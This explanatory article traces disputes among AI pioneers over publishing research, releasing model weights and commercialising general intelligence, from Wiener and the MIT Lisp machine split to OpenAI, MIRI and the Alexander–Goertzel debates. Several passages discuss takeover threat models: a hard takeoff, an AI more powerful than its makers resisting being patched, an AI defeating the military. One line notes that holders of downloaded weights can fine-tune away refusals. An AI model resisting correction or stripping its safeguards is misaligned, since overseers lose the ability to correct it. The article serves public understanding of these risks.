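# Disagreements among AI pioneers over openness and commercialisation of general intelligence

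## What do "open", "commercial" and "general intelligence" mean in this dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers and companies trying to build it have disagreed for decades about whether to publish the research, whether to give finished models away, and whether companies that have to earn money should do this work. The disagreement recurs in the history of the best-known laboratories. DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and now controls one of the most valuable private companies in the world. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024, each with its own approach to how much to publish and sell. In 2026 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, took his former colleagues to trial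 over OpenAI's shift to profit-making and lost because he had sued too late (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026).

In much of this dispute, people use the same words to mean different things. A laboratory can be open in some respects but not others, and it can truthfully deny being a business in one sense while being one in another.

### What a laboratory can open

Papers describe a laboratory's methods and results. Code includes the programs that train a model and the programs that run it. Training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learns, and the weights are the numbers it has learned by the end of training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A company can also let people use a model on its own servers without releasing any of these materials. Publishing the weights does not reveal the laboratory's decisions, such as who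 sits on its board, what it has promised in contracts, and why it released one model and held back another.

A paper alone is now less useful for reproducing a leading model than it once was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a university could not build one even from a paper that explained everything. Anyone who has the weights can use the model without repeating that spending, which is a large part of why people disagree about releasing them.

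*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, programmable, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the benefits and risks of a release depend on which components the developer makes available, so "open or closed?" is usually too coarse a question.

Suppose a doctor in Nairobi wants to use Heron, an invented language model, to draft medical notes in Swahili. Its maker could release the model in any of five ways.

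1. The company publishes a paper. The doctor can study the method, criticise it and borrow ideas, but she cannot put a single question to Heron.
2. The company offers hosted access through a chat application. She can use Heron and report its mistakes, on the company's terms. The company can see her requests, close her account or change the model overnight.
3. The company lets outside software call Heron and lets customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. She can now build a note-taking tool and improve its Swahili, but her patients' data travel to the company's servers.
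4. The company posts the weights for download. She can run Heron on the hospital's own machines, adapt it as she likes and keep using it if the company fails. She still cannot find out what Heron learned from, or why its Swahili was poor to begin with.
5. The company releases weights, data and code under a licence that permits any use. She can check how much Swahili medical text the training data contained, fill the gap and, with enough computing power, train Heron again from the start.

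Suppose that six months later the company discovers that Heron gives good instructions for breaking into hospital record systems. If Heron runs only on the company's servers, engineers can correct it for every user or switch it off. They can do neither to copies of the weights that people have downloaded, because those run on the holders' own machines without any contact with the company. The company can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a holder who wants the harmful instructions can fine-tune away whatever refusals remain. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the old file down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats that as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined one needs only one surviving copy.

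In a staged release, a developer publishes smaller or restricted versions first and watches for harm. This delays the release of the full model's weights but does not make it reversible. Whether the benefits of downloadable weights justify that risk is a separate and fiercely disputed question.

### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Companies often call such models "open source", a term borrowed from software. Its settled meaning there is that the developer publishes the human-readable code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Weights fit that meaning badly because they result from training and reveal little about how the model was trained.

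White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, tried to clear this up by separating two properties that the word "open" runs together. Openness, in their usage, concerns the licence: may people use, change and redistribute the thing freely? Completeness concerns how much of the work the developer has released. They list 17 components and sort them into three cumulative classes:

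| Class | What it adds |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and testing the model, with test data and supporting software |
| I, Open Science | Training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper, and weights saved at intermediate points in training |

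A release must contain every component its class requires, and a restrictive licence can disqualify even a complete release. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, was released with its weights, data and code, but White and colleagues call it only "source-available" because its licence restricts how people may use it. Meta's Llama models also have restrictive licences, and Meta has not released their training code.

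The lowest class requires neither training data nor training code, so a well-documented open-weight model under a permissive licence can count as open within the framework, though it is far from complete. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, thinks that bar is too low. In the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (August 2026), he calls the release of weights alone "open distribution" and sets the standard for openness at the Open Science class. He argues that without the data and code, outsiders cannot study how training material shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations, and can only guess from the finished system's behaviour.

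The strongest reply to a demand for all the data comes from within the open-source movement. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the definition of open-source software, requires code, weights and all the training data that a developer can legally share, but accepts a detailed description of the rest. Hospitals cannot publish patient records, and the Initiative argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Critics answer that nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without its data. The two positions overlap, since Landay would also accept a thoroughly documented, auditable account of the data, and both standards exclude the usual weights-only release.

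When volunteers tested real models against the Initiative's definition, research systems such as Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed. So when people argue about "open-sourcing" the most capable models, they are nearly always arguing about whether to release the weights.

### What counts as commercial

"Commercial" can mean that a laboratory takes investors' money, sells products, or answers to shareholders who choose its directors. A laboratory can do one of these without the others.

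A laboratory can take investment without selling products, as OpenAI did for a short time in 2019. In March, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would take private investment but was working exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only once it had created safe AGI. By July it had agreed to make Microsoft its preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license its technology but was not obliged to, and that the income would fund its work on AGI.

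Control is different from ownership. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. In practice, though, nearly all the Foundation's directors also took seats on the company's board, so the people who could dismiss the company's directors were mostly those directors themselves.

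Three legal forms come up repeatedly in the dispute.

A nonprofit has no shareholders and must devote its income to its stated purpose. It can accept donations and charge for services, but it cannot offer investors a share of its profits, which makes it hard to raise billions of dollars.

OpenAI devised the capped-profit company in 2019. Investors and employees can earn up to a fixed limit, and any profit above that limit goes to a nonprofit. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

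A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This legal form does not limit profit. Anthropic and OpenAI's present company are both public benefit corporations.

That duty to balance is loose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the law that governs OpenAI's company, directors meet it if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that at least some sensible people would accept. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, not the public that is supposed to benefit. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which is about $17 billion of stock at the $852 billion valuation that Eadicicco and Duffy give for OpenAI.

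If OpenAI were listed on a national stock exchange, owning $2 million of its shares would be enough to sue over its mission. A listing would bring in many new owners with an interest in its profits, and would also let far more of them sue. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, but in September Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* that Altman, the chief executive, had put the plan on hold, citing safety.

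### Where "AGI" came from, and what hangs on it

An early use of the term appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for diplomacy to contain. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation.

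The phrase spread by another route, starting in about 2002, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was co-editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought that title was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel concedes that the name has problems because no real intelligence is completely general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means outside abstract mathematics.

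The meaning of AGI matters because laboratories have made promises that depend on it. OpenAI hoped to put off the question of returns until it had built safe AGI, and Brockman distinguished between technology that OpenAI might license and technology that it would not. Both positions required some way of telling when AGI had been built. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. For the purposes of their contract, however, OpenAI and Microsoft may have defined it as a product that generates $100 billion in profits, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. These definitions could give opposite answers, since a company might make $100 billion from subscriptions and advertising with a system that still fails at most jobs, or build a system that does most jobs and sell it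 too cheaply to make that much.

Under the contract, Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so a lot of money depended on who could declare it. In October 2025 the companies softened the clause by securing important Microsoft rights until 2032, and in April 2026 they dropped it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* explains that Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 however far the technology advances. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the change eliminated the independent panel that would have ruled on whether AGI had arrived. Both companies had strong reasons to define AGI, but they replaced the term with a fixed date in their contract, while the public promises still depend on it.

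Superintelligence, a term often used alongside AGI, means AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Like AGI, it has no agreed test.

### The people

Altman and Musk came to the subject as founders and funders. The others came as researchers or writers, though most have since started a company or an institute.

| Person | Role | Place in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Researcher and founder | Co-founded DeepMind and stayed to lead it after the sale to Google |
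| Shane Legg | Researcher and founder | Co-founded DeepMind; suggested the name AGI |
| Ilya Sutskever | Researcher and founder | Co-founded OpenAI and served as its chief scientist; later co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Sam Altman | Founder and investor | Co-founded OpenAI and runs it |
| Elon Musk | Founder and funder | Co-founded and funded OpenAI, left its board in 2018, later started the rival company xAI |
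| Dario Amodei | Researcher and founder | Led research at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic, which he runs |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Researcher | Pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers |
| Yoshua Bengio | Researcher and founder | Pioneer of neural networks in Montreal; founded LawZero, a nonprofit safety laboratory |
| Yann LeCun | Researcher and founder | Pioneer of neural networks, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, and a leading defender of open models |
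| Andrew Ng | Researcher and founder | Co-founded the Google Brain research team and the teaching company Coursera; defends open models |
| Fei-Fei Li | Researcher and founder | Led the creation of ImageNet, a public image collection that transformed computer vision |
| Stuart Russell | Researcher | Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook; argues for strict safety rules |
| Ben Goertzel | Researcher and founder | Popularised the term AGI; favours open, decentralised development |
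| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Researcher, writer and founder | Co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; an early and persistent voice on the risk of human extinction |

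## How did AI researchers treat publication and business before the large laboratories?

Researchers argued over secrecy and money long before any company set out to build general intelligence. The early disputes were mostly about other subjects, such as missiles, a new kind of computer and the price of journals, but they shaped what AI researchers later expected of one another. Some of the same people took part in both the early and later disputes.

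### Wiener's refusal

Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts that he developed a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked for a paper that Wiener had written for a government defence committee. Wiener refused and published his reply in the Atlantic Monthly in January 1947.

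In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) granted that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but he argued that nobody could treat that custom as harmless after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In his view, the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He also argued that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately.

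In the same letter Wiener attacked secrecy. During the war the military had restricted discussion even among scientists on the same project, and he thought that continuing this in peacetime would lead to the death of science. He accepted that sharing had to be limited when lives were at stake, but he wanted scientists to help set the limits: "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate."

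Wiener admitted that his refusal was a formality, since the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the American socialist newspaper Labor Action, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and thought that Wiener's less scrupulous critics had the better logic. The criticism is fair for a paper that was already in a government archive. It is weaker against Wiener's announcement that he did not expect to publish future work that militarists could misuse, because nobody could request unpublished work from an archive.

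He later extended his worry to business. In a talk at Wabash College in Indiana, which Time reported in *The Danger of Importance*, he warned that scientists' new importance to government and industry could damage their intellectual health. He recalled that American science before the war had depended largely on individual scholars who shared their work voluntarily.

Wiener's letter was about weapons, not general intelligence, but he had already faced the difficulty that AI laboratories would later have when they considered withholding a result. A researcher who withholds a result has to decide who may have it, and may only delay the people he fears.

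### The Lisp machine split

A quarrel over business divided the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory around 1980. The programmers who ran the lab's computers called themselves hackers, then a compliment. Richard Stallman, one of these programmers, describes in *The Road to GNU* (1983) how they let outsiders use the machines as guests and left file protection out of their operating system so that anyone could find and fix a fault in any program. He gave away his text editor, Emacs, on condition that people who extended it sent their extensions back.

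The lab had also built a personal computer designed to run large programs in Lisp, a language popular with AI researchers. Other institutions wanted one. Richard Greenblatt, who had led the work, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005) that the lab had made about 30 and that buyers were willing to pay $80,000 each in advance. He proposed using those advance payments to fund a company. Hackers would run it, it would grow slowly, and its staff could keep working part-time at the lab. He put in $10,000 of his own, and a colleague's father added about $100,000.

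Most of the team doubted that this was enough money or that Greenblatt could run a company. Russell Noftsker, a former lab administrator who had gone into industry, joined them in founding Symbolics with venture capital. Greenblatt and the few who stayed with him founded Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). Both companies licensed the lab's software from MIT.

Stallman called Noftsker's move a stab in the back. Dan Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, replied decades later that this was "pure hogwash". His *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* argues that a computer company needs capital and that Greenblatt's colleagues had good reason to doubt him as a chief executive.

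The two men also disagree about how much damage Symbolics did to the lab. Stallman says it hired nearly everyone it could, then accused LMI's part-time staff of a conflict of interest, so they had to leave MIT too and he was left as "the last hacker". Weinreb says Symbolics took only four full-time employees and one part-timer from the lab at its founding, and disputes the figure of 14 that he found in Phillips (1999), *If it works, it's not AI*. David Moon, another founder, agreed with Weinreb in a comment on the *Rebuttal*, but thought that others had followed later, and wondered whether Symbolics had attracted them or Stallman had driven them away.

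Losing even the lower number of people could have seriously harmed the lab, because they kept its computers running. Stallman writes that one of the lab's main machines broke in February 1982 and nobody ever repaired it.

Weinreb adds that the same people would have left even if there had been only one company. This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's plan to share them with the lab, though Weinreb thought sharing was less honest than leaving. Some of the founders had seen earlier companies exploit MIT's facilities and wanted a clean break. Weinreb remembers the group feeling guilty when one of them borrowed a telephone tool from the lab for a few hours.

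For about a year the lab, Symbolics and LMI pooled their improvements to the Lisp machine's operating system. Symbolics ended this in March 1982. The lab could still use Symbolics's improvements, but could no longer add them to the version that LMI also used. Stallman saw this as an attempt to destroy LMI, the smaller company. Weinreb replies that Symbolics, which had signed the same MIT licence as LMI, simply declined to give its work to a competitor, and that LMI kept its own changes proprietary too.

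The two sides disagree less about the contract than they seem to. In *My Lisp Experiences and the Development of GNU Emacs*, Stallman (2002) accepts that it required the companies only to let MIT use their changes, and that programmers at both had kept contributing to the common version though they were not obliged to. The remaining disagreement is a moral one about whether Symbolics wronged anyone by ending a voluntary practice that others had come to rely on.

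David Chapman, who had worked at the lab and joined neither company, vouched for Weinreb's version of events but agreed with Stallman that everyone should have had the lab's software. His reason was that taxpayers had paid for it, and he did not think the principle applied to software written outside universities. Weinreb pointed out that MIT held the copyright and that the lab had never had a rule making its software free.

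For about two years, Stallman retaliated by writing his own equivalents of Symbolics's new features so that LMI could use them. Weinreb says this made no difference to Symbolics, which rarely competed with LMI for sales, and that Symbolics caught him reading its code. Stallman answers that he was entitled to read the code at MIT, solved each problem differently, and later stopped looking at it. He also says Symbolics complained to MIT that his work had cost the company a million dollars. If Symbolics did complain, somebody there thought the copying mattered.

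Both companies eventually failed. LMI made about 35 machines to the lab's original design and for a while took in more cash than it spent. When it needed more capital, it turned to venture capitalists, who according to Greenblatt gained control, brought in new presidents and insisted on manufacturing hardware, which he wanted to leave to others. LMI went bankrupt. Symbolics had investors from the start and succeeded for several years, until cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough. Weinreb also blames poor management and long leases on offices the company turned out not to need.

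Replying to Chapman, Weinreb agreed that a new company is much better off without outside investors if it can manage it, but he saw no other way to bring a computer to market in time. LMI's history supports him on both points. The company started on advance payments but needed investors to go further, and those investors took control from its founder.

Stallman did not want to be involved with either company. He noted that even Greenblatt, who opposed proprietary operating systems, accepted proprietary applications. He also could not rebuild the old way of working at MIT, which claimed to own the Lisp machine software and tried to license anything useful that the lab produced. In 1983 he announced GNU, a complete replacement for the Unix operating system that he would give to everyone. The free software movement grew out of it. By "free" he meant that users had the freedoms that open-source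 licences now grant, whether or not they had paid for their copy.

The Lisp machine was a tool, and nobody in this quarrel was debating who should control an intelligent machine. Weinreb says that he and his colleagues were the lab's support group and that their work "wasn't artificial intelligence research". But much the same argument about investors returned once laboratories wanted to build general intelligence and needed far more capital than Symbolics did.

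### Expert systems and the "Dark Ages" panel

Many of Symbolics's sales depended on the promise of expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of them, the Authorizer's Assistant, helped American Express staff spot fraudulent card use over the telephone. According to Weinreb, Phillips credits it with an annual return on investment of 45 to 67 per cent. Its maker, Inference, also sold ART, a product for building expert systems. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019) covers the founding of Inference and of IntelliCorp, another company in the same business. Oil, computer and telephone companies started their own AI groups.

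By 1984 this enthusiasm was worrying more experienced researchers. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel discussion on the subject at that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. McDermott described a worst case five years ahead, in which the Pentagon's and Japan's big computing programmes had failed, every start-up had collapsed and nobody could get money for AI work. Some people were already calling this an "AI Winter". McDermott thought such a collapse unlikely, but wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

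Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more alarmed. He said big companies were filling their AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and that when those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department, whose research agency, DARPA, paid for much of the field. He was equally worried about commerce's effect on researchers. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more money for science than scientists to spend it on, because product development was drawing people away. He feared that newcomers would think a doctorate meant building another expert system.

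Schank included himself in the criticism. He had just started an educational software company, and he recalled a colleague warning him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. He had replied that he could do it all in ten years, but he had not.

Others on the panel were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shake-out among the companies, but thought enough systems would succeed to keep government money coming. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built R1, a successful expert system at Digital Equipment Corporation, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. He thought they would learn what the technology could do and lower their expectations. When an audience member asked for other systems that were working well, McDermott named several, but he knew little about how much those outside Digital were used.

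B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State hoped the commercial work would split off, leaving researchers free to return to research. He thought a smaller boom, which he called an "AI dusk", might even be good for the field.

Weinreb dates the backlash to about 1988, and DARPA cut its funding in the late 1980s. Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about the funding. Much of Drew McDermott's worst case had come true, close to when he said it might. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to overselling. Cheap workstations would have hurt Symbolics even if nobody had exaggerated what expert systems could do, so its decline alone does not confirm Schank's theory.

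General intelligence was at least in the background of this argument. Schank complained that his colleagues talked as if they had solved the problem of intelligence when they were "nowhere near the solution". Chandrasekaran was somewhat relieved that AI researchers no longer went around promising to clone the human mind. The panel feared that selling products would distract people from a distant scientific goal. No panelist proposed selling products to pay for work toward that goal, as OpenAI and Anthropic later did.

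### Free journals and a company laboratory

In 2001 forty researchers resigned from the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, a journal that charged for access, and supported the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which was free to read. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among them. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, call the resignations a watershed and quote the editors' letter, which asked for immediate and universal access to articles "at a cost that excludes no one".

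Facebook soon had to accept the same habit to hire the people it wanted. Yann LeCun was a professor at New York University when he agreed in 2013 to set up the laboratory that became Facebook AI Research. By his own account, he set three conditions: he would stay in New York, he would keep his university post, and the laboratory would do its research openly, publishing its papers and releasing much of its code. The second condition resembles Greenblatt's plan to let people work for a company without leaving the university. Facebook could accept such terms more easily than Symbolics could have, because it sold advertising rather than the work its researchers published.

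In 2018 the publisher of *Nature* announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which would charge readers for access. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, another of the forty editors, organised a boycott, and thousands of researchers pledged not to write, review or edit for the new journal. The journal still began publishing in January 2019.

Both protests were about who pays to read a paper, not about general intelligence. A researcher could join either without promising to publish everything, and few published everything. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observe that AI researchers had strong norms of openness, yet often left out the models, data and code that others would need to repeat their work. The reasons were often practical or commercial.

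By 2018, fear of misuse was becoming another reason to restrict publication. The Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI published that year, held that AI research should remain open and accessible to all, but that restricting publication is prudent when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that these two principles conflict. Researchers were soon arguing over how to apply them in practice, after OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019.

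## Would sharing the research make general intelligence safer or more dangerous?

The argument over GPT-2 was about people misusing a text generator. Researchers who wanted to build general intelligence had been arguing since the 2000s about a larger danger, that published work might help somebody build a machine nobody could control. Few researchers were involved, and for a time the two sides worked together.

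### Goertzel and Yudkowsky

OpenCog, a project to build AGI as open-source software, got its first funding in 2008 from Ben Goertzel's company Novamente and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded. Goertzel became the institute's director of research. The partnership faded after the institute changed leaders, and *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) reports that the institute had come to prefer closed approaches. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

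Yudkowsky wanted designers to show in advance, by mathematical proof or something close to it, that an advanced AI would act for human benefit. Until they could, he believed, progress toward AGI brought the danger nearer, and publishing that progress let more people build on it. In 2009, when members of an online forum discussed rebuilding Eurisko, an early program that could revise its own rules, he urged caution. Others who shared his worry objected to open source in particular because, they argued, people who receive the code can launch the system as well as look for faults in it, so the hastiest of them decides when it is ready.

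In an October 2010 essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of safety will probably kill everyone. He complained that he had never found the full argument for it written down, so he assembled it himself. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so even an AI with roughly human values could drift into one with no respect for them. Once AI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it, which both camps called a hard takeoff. Goertzel noted that a person who fully accepted the Scary Idea should neither build AGI nor publish papers on how to build it.

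Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he did not think it likely. When he debated Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), both agreed at the start that humanity was on a risky course. Human values had changed a great deal over time, and Goertzel thought them fairly robust. He expected gradual progress until a system had plainly shown the intelligence of a very clever person, and a hard takeoff only after that. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real machine safe, because nobody knows how to turn "safe" into a precise mathematical goal.

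So he wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot maids, and study how they behaved. People would then know much more when they decided whether to continue or pause. Someone who expects an early hard takeoff cannot accept this plan, because any of the early systems might take off.

Goertzel and Pitt favoured developing AGI in the open, though they called their case an intuition rather than a proof. They distrusted any self-appointed elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone. They argued that more readers would find more faults in the code, and that a closed group could not reliably keep AGI from bad people, because somebody might take it by force or a member might defect. They also observed that terrorists had made little use of the dangerous technical knowledge already in public, apparently because few people with the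 skill to apply it join terrorist groups. They admitted that nobody could measure how much protection this shortage of skill gave. The protection would be weaker if developers released finished software that took little skill to run.

They also wanted to start soon, because the same ideas would take longer to develop on the computers of 2012 than on later ones, which would give work on ethics more time to keep up. This argument would weaken as computers got faster, and it supported building early more than building openly.

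In *Open Source AI* (2008), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin had raised a political objection to the institute's position. The institute's long-time leader wanted strict constraints on AI design but had expressed contempt for politics. Hibbard asked who would enforce the constraints if governments did not, and whether the institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. He had found a real gap, since a small group that keeps its own work secret does nothing to restrain anyone else.

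### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

MIRI announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was trying to find clear concepts for problems that nobody could yet state precisely, and it could not predict what else those concepts might make possible. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which computes with upper and lower bounds so that errors cannot exceed what the user assumed. This makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and MIRI would want to share a discovery like that as widely as possible. But the concepts might instead resemble probability theory, which cannot classify a picture of a cat by itself but was central to inventing machine-learning methods that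 can. MIRI might not know for years which kind of discovery it had made.

MIRI also meant secrecy to help its researchers think. Many of them shied away from ideas whose dangerous uses they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues and worry about its dangers only if they wanted to publish it. MIRI added that its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and took a long time to explain.

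The institute acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems. Goertzel and Pitt had expected openness to help outsiders find mistakes, and the policy would prevent that too. The evidence that secrecy improved the research consisted of the researchers' own impressions.

MIRI conceded that its worry would matter less if AGI was close, because deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would then produce it without MIRI's theories. Today's strongest systems did come out of deep learning, so the risk that MIRI's papers would have sped anyone up now looks smaller than it did in 2018. Unlike Norbert Wiener, who had refused to help people build missiles, MIRI withheld work meant to make AI safe, because it could not be sure the work would have no other effect.

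### Alexander's case against open AI

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that anything they developed would be available to everyone. Within a week, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The founders discussed the essay by email, and Willison (2024) quotes Ilya Sutskever restating part of its argument.

Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on. The argument has three premises:

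1. There will be a hard takeoff, so nobody will have time to correct mistakes.
2. A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one.
3. Once the research is public, many people can act on it, including the most careless.

If all three are true, the most careless developer sets the pace and the first superintelligence will probably be unsafe. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control.

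His main evidence for a hard takeoff was evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears. Getting from there to people with nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more. He inferred that most of the difficult design work comes well before human-level intelligence, and that after it researchers might only have to simulate more neurons. He gave the example of an AI that was as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun.

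So far AI has improved over years, through a succession of better models, and making those models larger has taken far more than adding a zero to the code. This fits Goertzel's forecast of a gradual climb to the human level better than it fits Alexander's example. It does not rule out a hard takeoff after AI reaches that level, once it can do most of the work of designing its successors. Goertzel also thought this was possible, but would not give a probability.

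Safe AI seems almost by definition harder to build than unsafe AI, since safety is an extra requirement. Alexander gave two further reasons. Google Maps has told people to drive off cliffs, and Google quietly patches such faults, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being patched. Testing a weak system would also reveal little about how it would behave once it was much stronger.

The outcome of the race depends on how much harder safe AI is to build. If safety takes another week, a developer with a small lead can do the work and still finish first, but no likely lead would cover another ten years. A participant in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that an AI may need certain safe properties to work well in the real world at all, which would give even Dr. Amoral a reason to include them. And if Dr. Good publishes a safety method that takes no extra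 effort to add, Dr. Amoral has little reason to leave it out.

Hibbard disputed that many people could act on the research. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, and he wanted public opinion to turn overwhelmingly against secret projects of that size. The cost of training leading models supports him, because only wealthy companies and governments could be Dr. Amoral, the careless developer in Alexander's argument. But there are several of these, and Alexander's argument requires only one to be careless. Released weights also weaken Hibbard's reply, because anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of training.

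Secrecy might also fail. Alexander himself mentioned that the Soviet Union stole the plans for the American atomic bomb. But even temporary secrecy would give Dr. Good more time for testing, provided he was ahead. Alexander had the impression from people in the field that careless teams were moving faster than anyone had expected, and he feared that Dr. Good was not ahead. He wondered whether OpenAI's openness was a desperate attempt by a careful team to catch up.

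Alexander also considered the danger that OpenAI's founders most wanted to prevent, one company controlling the technology. He thought competitors would overtake a monopolist, as Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft, or the government would break it up. If an AI could defeat the American military before the government noticed, that would mean a fast takeoff, and sharing the research would not help. Even Google ruling the world did not seem to him nearly as bad as human extinction. This is the weakest part of the essay, because Alexander relies on the government remaining independent of the company it has to restrain and says little about a company that gains power gradually with the government's support.

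### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Sam Altman and Elon Musk had answered a version of Alexander's objection in an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes. Altman said that people can stop the occasional villain because most people are good and can act together. He expected many AIs to stop bad actors in the same way, but thought nothing could counteract a single dominant AI that went wrong.

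Goertzel and Pitt had described how this might work, drawing on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. If a society of roughly equal AGIs shared similar ethics, they could correct any member that started to misbehave. This would work best if they could read one another's thoughts. The OpenCog design included a translator for this, but nobody had built it yet. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that such a society would offer no protection if one member went through a hard takeoff and left the others behind, though they hoped the rest might still respond in time.

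The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom thought this was a poor argument for openness. He made his case in a 2016 technical report, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2017 as *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He argued that AIs might restrain one another without protecting people, just as competition among modern humans did little to protect other human species. AIs might also interact in ways nobody intended, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

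Some technologies may favour attackers no matter how power is distributed among AIs. If anyone can cheaply engineer a destructive microbe and nobody can afford a defence, having more independent actors makes it more likely that one of them will release one.

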